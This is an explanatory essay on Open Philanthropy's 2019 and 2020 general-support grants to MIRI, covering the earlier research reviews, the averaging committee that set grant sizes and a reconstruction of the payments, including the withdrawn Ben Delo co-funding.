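# Open Philanthropy's 2019 and 2020 grants to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

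## Why Open Philanthropy funded MIRI

Open Philanthropy was a US grantmaker that advised Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, on its giving. It was called the Open Philanthropy Project until about 2019 and has been called Coefficient Giving since November 2025. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. At the time of the grants, its staff worked mainly on the theory of AI alignment, the problem of building a very capable AI system that reliably does what its makers intend. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $2,652,500 to MIRI in February 2019 and another of $7,703,750 in February 2020, which MIRI (2020) announced as its largest grant to date.

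Both grants were general support, which a grantee may spend on anything within its mission. Such a grant relies on the grantee's judgement, so the case for it has to be a case for the organisation. Open Philanthropy publicly expressed doubts about the research it was funding, but it also practised what it called hits-based giving, accepting that most of its grants might achieve little in the hope that a few would achieve a great deal. Under that policy, it could support work it expected to fail if it saw a real chance of a very large success.

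The public records of the two grants contain very little reasoning. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) covers the merits in half a sentence, stating that the staff saw the basic pros and cons much as they had in past write-ups. The other half explains that a committee's combined judgement set the size of the grant. Open Philanthropy reused the sentence for the 2020 grant, on a page of three short paragraphs. The past write-ups concern grants of $500,000 in 2016 and $3.75 million in 2017, so this section has to take the reasons from them.

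### The 2016 review

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and for years it mostly wrote about the dangers of advanced AI and ran conferences. In 2013 it took its present name and turned to mathematics. Its research agenda, Agent Foundations, dealt with how an ideal reasoner would think and decide. Open Philanthropy's staff knew the institute well. Holden Karnofsky, the executive director, had published a critique of it in 2012, and MIRI (2016) listed several public exchanges that followed. In its write-up of the 2016 grant, Open Philanthropy said its conversations with MIRI were part of the reason it took up AI risk as a cause.

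The same write-up described MIRI as part of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, and as outside mainstream academia. Few people had the background to judge MIRI's work, so Open Philanthropy's staff asked it for its most noteworthy output of the previous 18 months and received five papers or results. The selection favoured newer researchers because Open Philanthropy wanted to know what an extra hire would contribute.

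Four of the five concerned logical uncertainty, which is doubt about things that calculation alone could settle. An outside reviewer gave an example in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). Nobody knows the 10^100th decimal digit of pi, yet on the traditional account the probability that it is a 7 must be zero or one, because the digit is already fixed. Intuitively the probability should be about one in ten, and MIRI wanted a consistent theory that gives such answers. The fifth concerned reflection, or how a system can reason reliably about systems like itself, for instance when software has to approve its own next version.

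Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei served as technical advisers, and two of them read each of four papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned outside reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student, though its breakdown by paper adds up to only seven outside reviews. The remaining item, a result on "logical induction", existed only as a presentation, which MIRI wanted kept confidential at the time. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's program officer for AI risk, therefore heard the presentation and reviewed the result themselves. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand how MIRI's agenda was meant to make AI safer. At the end, the staff and advisers met for a full day.

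The advisers generally did not think that solving the problems in MIRI's agenda would be crucial for reducing AI risk. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data. Open Philanthropy called its view on the agenda's relevance particularly tentative, and some advisers thought that versions of the programme could have significant value. The reviewers mostly found the papers technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy's staff compared the reviewed work as a whole to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, and the advisers thought a supervised student would do substantially better.

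The reviews varied more than that summary suggests. The outside reader of the reflection paper, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project. Another reader reviewed a paper on predicting the results of long computations and thought a competent graduate student could derive its main results "in a day or two", while a third found gaps in its proofs. One internal adviser called the reflection paper the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but rated it less promising than usual as safety research, arguing that real AI systems would reason by heuristics rather than by proving theorems.

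MIRI had predicted a cool reception. Nate Soares, then its executive director, had sent in forecasts beforehand, which he published in his *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016). He gave the four written papers chances of 20%, 8%, 25% and 10% of a "good" from outside reviewers, and thought "meh" was the most likely verdict for three of them. The reviews were generally as cool as he expected, but the reflection paper, which he had given a 10% chance, did best. His colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky had also expected such verdicts, because he thought the ideas that end up in a safe AI will probably have very simple cores, which will seem obvious to a reviewer who never struggled with the problem.

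Open Philanthropy reported the strongest form of MIRI's prediction, which was that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress, unless they had far more discussion than they had time for. If that is true, the reviews are weak evidence about progress. But the defence is awkward because it leaves outsiders with hardly any way to tell good work of this kind from bad, and Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw no compelling alternative test. The defence is much weaker against the verdict on relevance, which came largely from the advisers and from Dewey, who had talked with MIRI at length.

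### Why it gave anything

Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year, probably for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers. It decided against this because of the review. The staff thought one could argue for any figure between zero and $1.5 million a year, and they chose $500,000 as the one that best signalled their attitude. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016), Stuart Russell's new group at Berkeley, announced a grant from Open Philanthropy of $5,555,550 over five years, more than twice as much per year as MIRI got. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support* (2016) dates MIRI's award to the same month as that announcement.

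Several of the reasons for giving MIRI anything were bets on the future:

- The staff distrusted their own assessment. MIRI had worked on AI risk for years when almost nobody else did, and Christiano, the adviser who had thought longest about these questions, was also the most optimistic about its work. If the research was better than it looked, support would be worth a lot, since traditional funders were unlikely to provide it.
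- Money for MIRI would add to the number of people thinking hard about AI safety, mostly without drawing them away from better places. MIRI was also unusually pessimistic about how hard safety would be, and Open Philanthropy wanted someone in the field looking for ways that standard approaches could go wrong.
- The research might improve. MIRI had done full-time technical work only since 2013, and in May 2016 it had announced a second agenda closer to ordinary machine learning.

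Other reasons were closer to payment for services rendered. The advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that MIRI deserved something for its early work on the value alignment problem, which it had written about in depth as early as 2001. MIRI had also helped to launch other projects that Open Philanthropy funded, including the Center for Applied Rationality, and the staff thought this record made further unforeseen benefits likely. MIRI's senior people had put a great deal of time into the review. The staff thought a "participation grant" was fair in return, and Open Philanthropy expected to ask for more of their time later. Finally, MIRI shared Open Philanthropy's values and could use the money right away.

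However, the staff still did not find MIRI's research convincing, "despite putting a great deal of effort" into understanding the case for it. They also believed that MIRI's undiplomatic way of talking about alignment had made some mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem, and that MIRI's researchers had too little experience with machine learning. Soares, responding for MIRI, called the criticisms generally reasonable but maintained that the papers had been steps towards logical induction, a better result that the outside reviewers had not seen.

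### Dewey's essay and MIRI's replies

Open Philanthropy had promised to publish more about its evaluation of the research. Dewey gave the fullest account in an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2017, before the second grant. He gave his own views and warned that some of them were very likely mistaken, since colleagues and advisers had disagreed with parts of the draft.

Dewey first laid out MIRI's argument. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and past some point people may be unable to intervene. If nobody has a satisfying account of how such a system should reason and decide, its designers will make many mistakes, and even small ones could be catastrophic. So researchers should work out that account first. Dewey accepted much of this, agreeing that existing theories were inadequate and that people should be very worried if they have no description of what an advanced system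 is doing.

He doubted that MIRI's kind of theory would supply the description. He knew of no case where a complete set of axioms for an AI system had helped anyone fix or design a real one. Few AI researchers strongly supported the agenda, even among thoughtful ones who cared about safety. He put the chance that a mature version of it would help significantly at roughly 20%, assuming people did little other alignment research. He lowered this to about 10% because he saw more promise in training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of.

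Ten per cent is not small for a programme that few others would fund, and Dewey was keen for some of this work to be funded. But he thought MIRI was already about the right size for the purpose, and said he was ambivalent about using Good Ventures' money to expand it.

Soares replied in the comments, accepting most of the reconstruction but objecting to its emphasis. He said MIRI worried about choices that look minor early on but cause serious problems later, such as the way the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, a decision from the early 1970s that was still causing security holes decades afterwards. MIRI did not think an AI system had to be free of bugs or proven safe. As precedents, he cited Bayes, Turing and Shannon, whose theories shaped how engineers think but were not designs for any machine.

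The two sides disagreed more about the alternatives to MIRI's mathematics than about the mathematics itself. In his comments on the 2016 reviews, Soares had guessed that he and the advisers differed on two questions that no review of a single paper could settle: how hard it would be to align a smarter-than-human system without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and whether basic research could change what kind of AI came first.

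### Logical induction and the 2017 grant

By then MIRI had written up its unpublished result. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gave an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language, such as that of arithmetic, and refines those probabilities over time. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explained the idea by comparing it to a stock market. Each statement is a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, and the reasoner's probabilities are the prices at which it will buy or sell. The reasoner is a logical inductor if, very roughly, no trading strategy that runs in a reasonable (polynomial) time and risks only limited losses can make unlimited profits against it.

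If the reasoner kept pricing shares in "this digit of pi is a 7" at 30 cents for each new digit, a simple trader could keep selling it those shares and grow rich as the true digits came in. A logical inductor therefore has to move its price towards 10 cents, unless there is some quick way to predict the digits. "Logical Induction" derives many other properties from the same requirement. For example, the probabilities respect logic in the limit, so if one statement implies another, the first does not end up more likely than the second.

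Open Philanthropy obtained a very positive outside review of this work. The reviewer was a machine learning researcher interested in AI safety who was generally regarded as outstanding in the field, and at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers shared that opinion. On its page for the 2017 grant, Open Philanthropy said it had found nobody else with comparable credentials who was similarly excited about MIRI's research. It did not name the reviewer or publish the review.

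Largely because of this review, Open Philanthropy renewed and increased its support sooner than planned, with $3.75 million over three years. This was more than the roughly $3 million it had decided against fourteen months earlier. The advisers had not changed their minds, and on balance their opinions still left the staff sceptical. But the staff now saw much better support for the claim that MIRI's research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable. That claim matters most to a hits-based funder, and one enthusiastic expert can bear on it more than several lukewarm ones. Open Philanthropy said it would not generally make such a grant to any lab on the strength of one review, and that it was also relying on the original case for funding MIRI. It had also made other AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach.

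The staff now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. In MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project*, Soares's institute explained that $1.25 million a year was half of a conservative estimate of what it could usefully spend in 2018–2020, and that the increase depended on its raising the other half elsewhere. Open Philanthropy usually avoided going above 50%, so that a grantee would not depend too heavily on a single funder. (For 2020 and 2021 MIRI put the share at roughly 60%.)

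### The case as it stood in 2019 and 2020

In 2016 Open Philanthropy wrote that it was unlikely to keep renewing its support two to three years on without a stronger case that MIRI's research was valuable. Elsewhere the same write-up gave a looser condition. Open Philanthropy planned a more in-depth reassessment after two years, and said a renewal would then probably need a stronger and easier-to-evaluate case for the research's relevance, "and/or" impressive results from the machine learning agenda, "and/or" some other new benefit.

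One favourable review arguably met the shorter wording of that standard. A highly qualified outsider had praised MIRI's best result, which no outside reviewer had assessed in 2016, and that is a good reason to think better of the research. It is hard to see how the review met the longer wording. The staff presented it mainly as an answer to their difficulty in judging technical quality, but the advisers' deeper objection had been that even good work of this kind would probably not matter for AI built by deep learning. The 2017 explanation does not address that objection or cite any results from the machine learning agenda. Outsiders also could not easily evaluate the case, because it rested on an unpublished review by an unnamed person.

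The condition did not yet apply in 2017, because Open Philanthropy had said from the start that it would probably renew after one year. The condition came due between August 2018 and August 2019. The February 2019 grant fell in the middle of that period and was the natural time for the promised reassessment. Open Philanthropy did not publish one then or in 2020. The staff and the committee may well have discussed MIRI's research in private, but they stated publicly that their view of the pros and cons had not changed much.

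Some of the earlier reasons had weakened by then. MIRI's participation in a 2016 review could hardly justify a grant in 2020, and Open Philanthropy should have been judging whether the young research programme had improved rather than hoping it would. The remaining reasons were the chance that the sceptics were wrong, the value of having unusual thinkers in the field, and MIRI's record of doing good in ways nobody had predicted. These are respectable reasons for a hits-based funder, but they give little guidance on how much to grant. In 2016 the staff had thought the same kind of case could support anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and the 2020 grant alone came to more than $3.8 million a year.

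Open Philanthropy acknowledged part of this difficulty in *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, which says its staff had found it particularly hard to understand each such grantee's strengths, weaknesses and impact well enough. They therefore planned to average the votes of a small group instead of relying on one officer's recommendation. Averaging probably explains why the later pages are so short, since several people can agree on an average without agreeing on the reasons for it.

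## How the committee set the size of a grant

Open Philanthropy averaged the votes of the Committee for Effective Altruism Support, which was made up of Open Philanthropy staff and trusted outside advisers who knew the organisations in question. In *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, Karnofsky announced that Open Philanthropy would experiment from 2019 with a new way of setting grant sizes for several of the largest grantees in effective altruism. MIRI (2019) reported that its February 2019 grant was part of the committee's first round and that Open Philanthropy planned to size any later MIRI grants the same way.

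### From votes to awards

Open Philanthropy last updated its account of the procedure in September 2019, five months before MIRI's second grant. The grantees sent in materials, which the members read. The members then met to discuss them, and one of their topics was each organisation's room for more funding, meaning how much more money it could put to good use. After that, each member submitted a "vote", which was a complete division of a set budget among the grantees. A member could also vote to save part of the budget for later giving. Open Philanthropy then averaged the votes:

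award to a grantee = (sum of all members' allocations to that grantee) ÷ (number of members)

Saving counts like another grantee in this calculation, so a member who doubts all the applicants can favor saving the money over giving it to the least bad of them.

This hypothetical example has four committee members, three grantees and a budget of $10 million. All figures are invented and in millions of dollars.

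| | Grantee A | Grantee B | Grantee C | Saved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Member 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Member 3 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| Member 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 10 |
| Average (the award) | 4 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Median | 4.5 | 2 | 0 | 2.5 | 9 |

The averages always add up to the budget. Each member's row totals $10 million, so the four rows total $40 million, and dividing by four gives $10 million. The medians may not add up to the budget. With four votes, the median is the midpoint of the middle two, and here the medians leave $1 million unassigned.

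Grantee C gets $1.5 million although three of the four members allocated it nothing. If Member 4 moved another $1 million from savings to C, C's award would rise by $250,000 and the saved sum would fall by the same amount. *Truthful Budget Aggregation* (de Berg, Freeman and colleagues, 2024) points out that averaging is equivalent to giving each voter an equal share of the budget to divide as they like. Each member here in effect controls $2.5 million, and no colleague can veto how they use it.

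C would do much worse under other voting rules. If the members decided each award by majority, C would get nothing. If they needed a consensus, any of the three sceptics could keep C at zero, and Member 4 could hold up A's money in return. A consensus rule tends to favour an organisation that nobody minds over one that a single member thinks is extraordinary. Open Philanthropy chose averaging over both because it wanted to leave room for individual judgement and keep its hits-based approach. This mattered for a grantee like MIRI, since in 2017 one enthusiastic expert had counted for more than several sceptical advisers.

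Averaging can also produce a sum that no member recommended, such as the $1.5 million for C. If C needed $3 million to open a laboratory, half of that might be useless. This problem matters less for general support to an organisation like MIRI, which could hire more or fewer researchers depending on what it received.

### What the committee was supposed to fix

Open Philanthropy gave two reasons for the experiment. As its grantees in effective altruism grew, it had trouble reaching satisfying judgements about how much each should get. It also thought that, because it supplied so much of their funding, they needed more oversight than it could provide with its limited understanding of them. It hoped involving more people would make its judgements less idiosyncratic and create "more points of accountability for each organization".

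It is reasonable to hope that averaging will protect a grantee from one officer's quirks, but it does little about a mistake that the whole group makes. Suppose four members each estimate the right figure with random errors of about the same typical size. If their errors are independent, averaging halves the typical error. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging reduces it by only about a fifth. The members talked before they voted, and Open Philanthropy called them "a small set of close-in people", so they probably shared many assumptions.

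Under the published procedure, committee members read what the organisations sent in, discuss it and vote. The procedure does not include gathering further information, as the 2016 review of MIRI did. Some members may have known MIRI's research very well, however, and may have drawn on the earlier review.

Open Philanthropy wrote that individual donors, particularly donors to these organisations, sometimes seemed to think its investigations had been deeper than they were. It hoped that explaining the committee's limits would help them understand its decisions. The warning is especially relevant to MIRI, because a donor who remembered the long review of 2016 could easily have assumed that the two much larger grants resulted from another such review.

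### Voting to move the average

Averaging is known to reward exaggeration. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2019) describes a voter who wants to split a budget 60/40 between two projects. If the first project has little support from others, this voter can bring the average closer to 60/40 by voting 100/0. In an example from de Berg and colleagues, one voter wants to give everything to the first of two projects and another wants an even split. Their honest votes average to 75/25, but the second voter can get exactly 50/50 by voting 0/100.

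The same trick works in the committee example. Both papers measure a voter's dissatisfaction by adding up the gaps between the outcome and the voter's preferred division. If everyone votes honestly, Member 4's gaps total $9 million. If Member 4 instead puts the whole $10 million on C, C's award rises from $1.5 million to $2.5 million, and the total falls to $8 million.

One member who exaggerates can do only limited harm, because each vote controls a quarter of the budget, but the other members have the same incentive to exaggerate. *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism* (2026) analyses players who each report a single number to be averaged. When every player's report is a best reply to the others, all but at most one of them exaggerate as far as the rules allow. An average of such votes would reveal little about what the members thought.

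When a group is voting on a single number, the usual way to discourage exaggeration is to take the median, which *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) also describes as attractive. Someone whose vote is above the median cannot raise it by voting higher. This is harder to do with a budget, because the medians for each item may not add up to the total. Freeman and colleagues discuss a rule that picks the division with the smallest total dissatisfaction, which fits the budget and gives nobody a reason to exaggerate. In the example, however, it would give $5 million to A, $2 million to B and nothing to C, and save $3 million. Dropping the highest and lowest votes before averaging, as skating competitions do, would also leave C with nothing. Both methods would therefore remove the influence of a lone enthusiast, which Open Philanthropy wanted to protect.

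Freeman and colleagues also devised a rule that would have suited the committee better, which they call independent markets. With four members, the rule adds five made-up votes for each item, evenly spaced from zero to a ceiling, and takes the median of all nine votes. It then raises the ceiling until the medians add up to the budget. In the example, the ceiling stops at about $5.33 million, which gives A $4 million, B $2 million and C about $1.33 million, with about $2.67 million saved. These figures are close to the plain average, and they would not change if Member 4 put everything on C.

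So a rule existed that kept most of the enthusiast's influence without rewarding exaggeration. But the paper appeared in May 2019, after the committee's first round, and the rule is harder to explain than a plain average. *Settling the Score* (2023), which compares rules for dividing a budget, rates the plain average as one of the two most promising, even though it can reward dishonest voting, and notes that it is easy to explain to laypeople.

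Nothing published shows that committee members exaggerated their votes. In the models, voters also know what they want and care only about getting it, which fits residents competing for a local budget better than colleagues trying to work out a good answer. A committee member who thinks colleagues may have useful information has a reason to let their votes affect the result. The members also met before voting, so anyone with an extreme opinion of a grantee would probably have had to defend it.

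### The other awards

The committee compared MIRI with other kinds of grantees as well as with other research groups. The table shows the awards that Open Philanthropy attributed to the committee and the amounts it listed for them.

| Grantee | Its work, or the purpose of the award | Awards |
|---|---|---|
| Centre for Effective Altruism | Supporting the effective altruism community | $2,756,250 in February 2019; $1,755,921 in September 2019; $4,146,795 in January 2020; $7,500,000 in February 2021 |
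| MIRI | AI alignment research | $2,652,500 in February 2019; $7,703,750 in February 2020 |
| 80,000 Hours | Career advice for talented graduates | $4,795,803 in February 2019; $3,457,284 at a later date |
| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | Doctoral places and programmes for new researchers | $939,263 in February 2020; $1,586,224 in May 2020; $3,121,861 at a later date |
| Global Priorities Institute, Oxford | Philosophy and economics of how to do the most good | $3,298,715 in April 2020 |
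| Ought | Research on breaking reasoning into small steps, for AI alignment | $1,593,333 in January 2020 |
| University of Oxford and Centre for Effective Altruism | An office for four organisations | $776,271, date not given |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | Visits by three researchers | $450,000 in May 2020 |

MIRI's second grant is the largest single award in the table, though the Centre for Effective Altruism received more in total. Ought was the only other grantee that worked mainly on technical AI alignment. A committee member dividing the budget therefore had to judge whether another million dollars would do more good in mathematics at MIRI or in career advice at 80,000 Hours. Expert opinion on MIRI's theorems helps with only part of that question, and a member could give MIRI a large share because they doubted the alternatives.

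The three awards of February 2019 total about $10.2 million, including money that Open Philanthropy added to MIRI's grant that November. This total is a rough guide to the scale of the first round, but not to the budget, because other grantees may have received part of the budget and committee members could save some of it.

The listed amounts may also differ from the averages the committee first produced. Good Ventures' *Ought — General Support (2020)* (2020) lists the January 2020 grant to Ought as $1,333,333, $260,000 less than Open Philanthropy's figure. For that month's grants to the Centre for Effective Altruism, Good Ventures lists $3,470,121 and Open Philanthropy lists $4,146,795. Later additions like the one to MIRI's grant would explain both gaps, though neither funder gave a reason.

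Open Philanthropy used the committee for only some of its grants in this area. It named Daniel Dewey as the sole investigator for a $1 million grant to Ought in November 2019, and two months later the committee set Ought's next award. Open Philanthropy named only Nick Beckstead as an investigator for the Global Priorities Institute's following grant, of about $3.3 million.

On the pages for MIRI's two grants, Open Philanthropy attributed the amount to the "committee for effective altruism support" and referred readers to its description of the procedure. On the pages for several other awards, such as the one to the Centre for the Governance of AI, it mentioned only a "committee reviewing the grant proposal". Members may have considered some of those proposals one at a time, with no common budget to divide. For MIRI, the published procedure is the best evidence of how the committee set the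 amounts.

### What outsiders could not see

Open Philanthropy did not publish the names or number of the committee's members, their individual votes or the size of the budget. Without the votes, outsiders cannot tell how widely the committee supported an award. In the example, C's $1.5 million came from one enthusiastic member and three who would have given nothing, but C would have received the same amount if all four had voted for $1.5 million. MIRI's $7.7 million could reflect broad confidence in the institute or the strong conviction of one or two members, and the difference would matter to a donor deciding whether to follow Open Philanthropy's lead.

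Without the names, outsiders also could not check the members' expertise or their ties to the grantees. In a small field, advisers who know the relevant organisations well may have friends or former colleagues there. The extra accountability that Open Philanthropy hoped for was therefore mostly internal. Several people now shared responsibility for each grantee, but grant pages now named the committee, rather than an officer, as the investigator. The members reviewed the pages on MIRI's grants but did not write them.

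Later criticism was mostly broader. *Doing EA Better*, a long critique by committed effective altruists, called the movement's decision-making "highly centralised, opaque, and unaccountable". *Criticism thread what things should OpenPhil improve on* noted that few specific criticisms of Open Philanthropy appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum. The charge of opacity fits the committee well, but the charge of centralisation fits less well because the committee gave several people a decision that one officer would otherwise have led.

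Open Philanthropy called the committee an experiment but published no assessment of how it went. Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020* noted only that the grants to 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism, among others, were part of the new approach. His *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021* did not mention the committee, and reported that Open Philanthropy had temporarily given lower priority to evaluating the impact of its grants.

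The committee lasted about three years. *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022* (Karnofsky and Berger, 2022) reports that Open Philanthropy launched a separate programme in 2021 to grow the part of effective altruism concerned with global health and wellbeing. In February 2022, Open Philanthropy replaced the committee with two teams, Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building and Effective Altruism (Global Health and Wellbeing).

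## The amounts, the payments and the donors

Open Philanthropy's yearly payments to MIRI probably rose by about half, from $2.8 million in 2019 to $4.4 million in 2020, although the 2020 grant was nearly three times as large as the 2019 grant. The 2019 grant came on top of a payment still due from the 2017 grant. By 2020 the 2017 grant had run out, so the 2020 grant had to cover most of what Open Philanthropy meant to give for two years.

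### The 2019 grant and the November increase

The grant that MIRI announced in April 2019 was for $2,112,500 over two years, or $1,056,250 a year. Open Philanthropy still owed the last $1.25 million of the 2017 grant, so MIRI expected about $2.31 million from Open Philanthropy in 2019. That was up from $1.4 million in 2018, which included $150,000 for a separate project to retrain people for AI safety work. For 2020, MIRI could count only on the second $1,056,250.

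In November 2019 Open Philanthropy raised the grant by $540,000, to $2,652,500, without publishing a reason. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) has a two-sentence update that doesn't give the size of the increase, which readers must calculate using MIRI's original announcement. MIRI did not mention the extra money in its fundraising appeal a month later.

Open Philanthropy may have added the $540,000 to keep up with MIRI's faster-than-planned growth. In *MIRI's 2019 Fundraiser* (2019), MIRI put its spending for the year at around $6 million, although it had forecast $4.4 million to $5.5 million a year earlier. Open Philanthropy's original $2.31 million would have been about 47% of the middle of that forecast, but it was only 38% of the $6 million. Adding $540,000 brings the share back to 47%. The match could be a coincidence, and it depends on Open Philanthropy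 having paid the extra money in 2019.

### How the 2020 grant fits with the money already promised

Open Philanthropy dates the second award to February 2020 but did not publish its page until 10 April, according to a bibliography that Leo (2022) edited for the Effective Altruism Forum. The sum of $7,703,750 looks oddly exact. It makes more sense with the second half of the original 2019 grant added:

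$7,703,750 + $1,056,250 = $8,760,000

$8,760,000 ÷ 2 years = $4,380,000 a year

Because the total is such a round number, Open Philanthropy probably chose a yearly figure first and then subtracted what it had already promised. MIRI also described the grant as a yearly amount, $4.38 million.

Later in 2020, MIRI (2020) reported that it had received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy that year. This suggests that Open Philanthropy spread its total payments evenly across 2020 and 2021. If it had instead paid half of the new grant each year, MIRI would have received about $4.91 million in 2020 and $3.85 million in 2021.

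The table reconstructs the payments on that basis, in dollars.

| Year | 2017 grant | 2019 grant | 2020 grant | Year's total | Stated or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1,250,000 | – | – | 1,400,000 | Stated by MIRI; the total includes the $150,000 retraining grant |
| 2019 | 1,250,000 | 1,596,250 | – | 2,846,250 | MIRI stated about $2.31 million; the other $540,000 is an inference |
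| 2020 | – | 1,056,250 | 3,323,750 | 4,380,000 | Total stated by MIRI; the amount from the 2020 grant is an inference |
| 2021 | – | – | 4,380,000 | 4,380,000 | Inferred from what remained of the 2020 grant |

The $540,000 in 2019 is the least certain entry. MIRI left it out of its sum for 2020 and 2021, and described the $1.06 million still to come as the second half of the 2019 grant, although it is half of only the original amount. MIRI most likely already had the extra money by the end of 2019.

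MIRI's tax filings, which the news organisation ProPublica summarises in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, offer a partial check. MIRI declared total contributions of $7.63 million for 2020, less than the new grant alone, so it cannot have counted the whole grant in that year. The summaries do not break contributions down by donor, and some of the money was not for MIRI's own use. For example, Good Ventures' *AI Impacts* (2020) lists $50,000 that went through MIRI to another research project, AI Impacts. The table leaves that sum out.

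### Ben Delo's part of the grant

Karnofsky (2019) announced on 7 November, in *Co-funding Partnership with Ben Delo*, that Open Philanthropy had found another large donor. Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency trading platform BitMEX, had recently signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise by wealthy people to give away most of their money. He planned to start with about $5 million a year, which Open Philanthropy would distribute among its "long-termist" grants, those it judged by their effect on the long-run future of civilisation. Effective Giving UK, a nonprofit that advised Delo and later became Longview Philanthropy, had initiated the arrangement. Open Philanthropy had rarely worked this closely with donors besides Moskovitz and Tuna.

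In April 2020, MIRI announced that $1.46 million of the new grant came from this partnership and about $6.24 million came from Open Philanthropy's main funders. MIRI thanked both Delo and Longview.

On 1 October 2020 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced charges against Delo and three colleagues for wilfully failing to maintain adequate controls against money laundering at BitMEX. Delo pleaded guilty on 24 February 2022, according to the office's *Founders Of Cryptocurrency Exchange Plead Guilty To Bank Secrecy Act Violations*. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Clemency Grants by President Donald J. Trump (2025-Present)* (2025) dates his pardon to 27 March 2025.

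Open Philanthropy abandoned the partnership because of the charges. In a note added to the original announcement, Karnofsky said that Open Philanthropy had "never received any funding from Ben Delo". Because it expected his money to arrive, it had told a few grantees that he was paying part of their grants. Moskovitz and Tuna paid the full amount instead. MIRI added its own note saying that the change did not affect the size of its grant.

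Delo paid for none of MIRI's grant, and the $1.46 million in MIRI's announcement was only planned. This is easy to miss because the correction is at the very bottom of MIRI's post and does not name the donors who replaced him. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2020), an entry in the database of Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, still lists the grant at $6,243,750, exactly $1.46 million below Open Philanthropy's figure. Perhaps nobody updated the entry, or the couple paid the remainder another way. Either way, $7,703,750 is the right figure for adding up Open Philanthropy's support for MIRI.

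The 2019 grant does not have this problem. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) lists the full $2,652,500, including the November increase. The partnership was announced that same month, but this entry makes it unlikely that Open Philanthropy meant to fund the increase with Delo's money.

Several of the committee's other 2020 awards show a similar gap. For example, Good Ventures' *80,000 Hours* (2020) gives $2,893,125 for a grant that Open Philanthropy lists at $3,457,284.

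| Grantee | Open Philanthropy's figure | Good Ventures' figure | Gap | Gap as a share of Good Ventures' figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ought | $1,593,333 | $1,333,333 | $260,000 | 19.5% |
| 80,000 Hours | $3,457,284 | $2,893,125 | $564,159 | 19.5% |
| Centre for Effective Altruism | $4,146,795 | $3,470,121 | $676,674 | 19.5% |
| MIRI | $7,703,750 | $6,243,750 | $1,460,000 | 23.4% |

Later additions to the grants could explain any one of these gaps, but they are unlikely to have come to the same percentage three times. Open Philanthropy probably planned to top up each award from Delo's money by a common formula. MIRI fits this pattern only when one includes the $1,056,250 already due to it from the 2019 grant. The main funders' planned contribution over the two years is then exactly $7.3 million, and $1.46 million is exactly 20% of that.

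The four gaps add up to about $2.96 million, which would be well within Delo's first year of giving. Neither funder has confirmed this explanation, and of the four sums, only MIRI's has a public link to Delo. If the explanation is right, the lower figures may have been the averages of the committee's votes, with Delo's money added afterwards. The committee could equally have divided a budget that already included his money.

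### Shares of MIRI's budget

MIRI expected Open Philanthropy's money to cover roughly 60% of its budgets for 2020 and 2021. That implies budgets averaging about $7.3 million a year. Before the grant, MIRI had forecast $6.4 million to $7.4 million for 2020, with $6.8 million as its best guess, and it expected to keep growing after that.

The next table compares the reconstructed payments with the expenses in MIRI's tax filings.

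| Year | Open Philanthropy's payments | MIRI's expenses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $1.40 million | $3.66 million | 38% |
| 2019 | $2.85 million | $6.05 million | 47% |
| 2020 | $4.38 million | $7.72 million | 57% |
| 2021 | $4.38 million | $6.81 million | 64% |

For 2020 and 2021 together, the share is 60%, as MIRI predicted. The share differs between the two years, even though the payments were probably equal, because MIRI spent more than the implied average of $7.3 million in 2020 and less in 2021.

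In 2017 Open Philanthropy aimed to provide about half of MIRI's budget. Neither organization explained why the share later rose to 60%. Open Philanthropy did not discuss MIRI's budget on its page for the 2020 grant.

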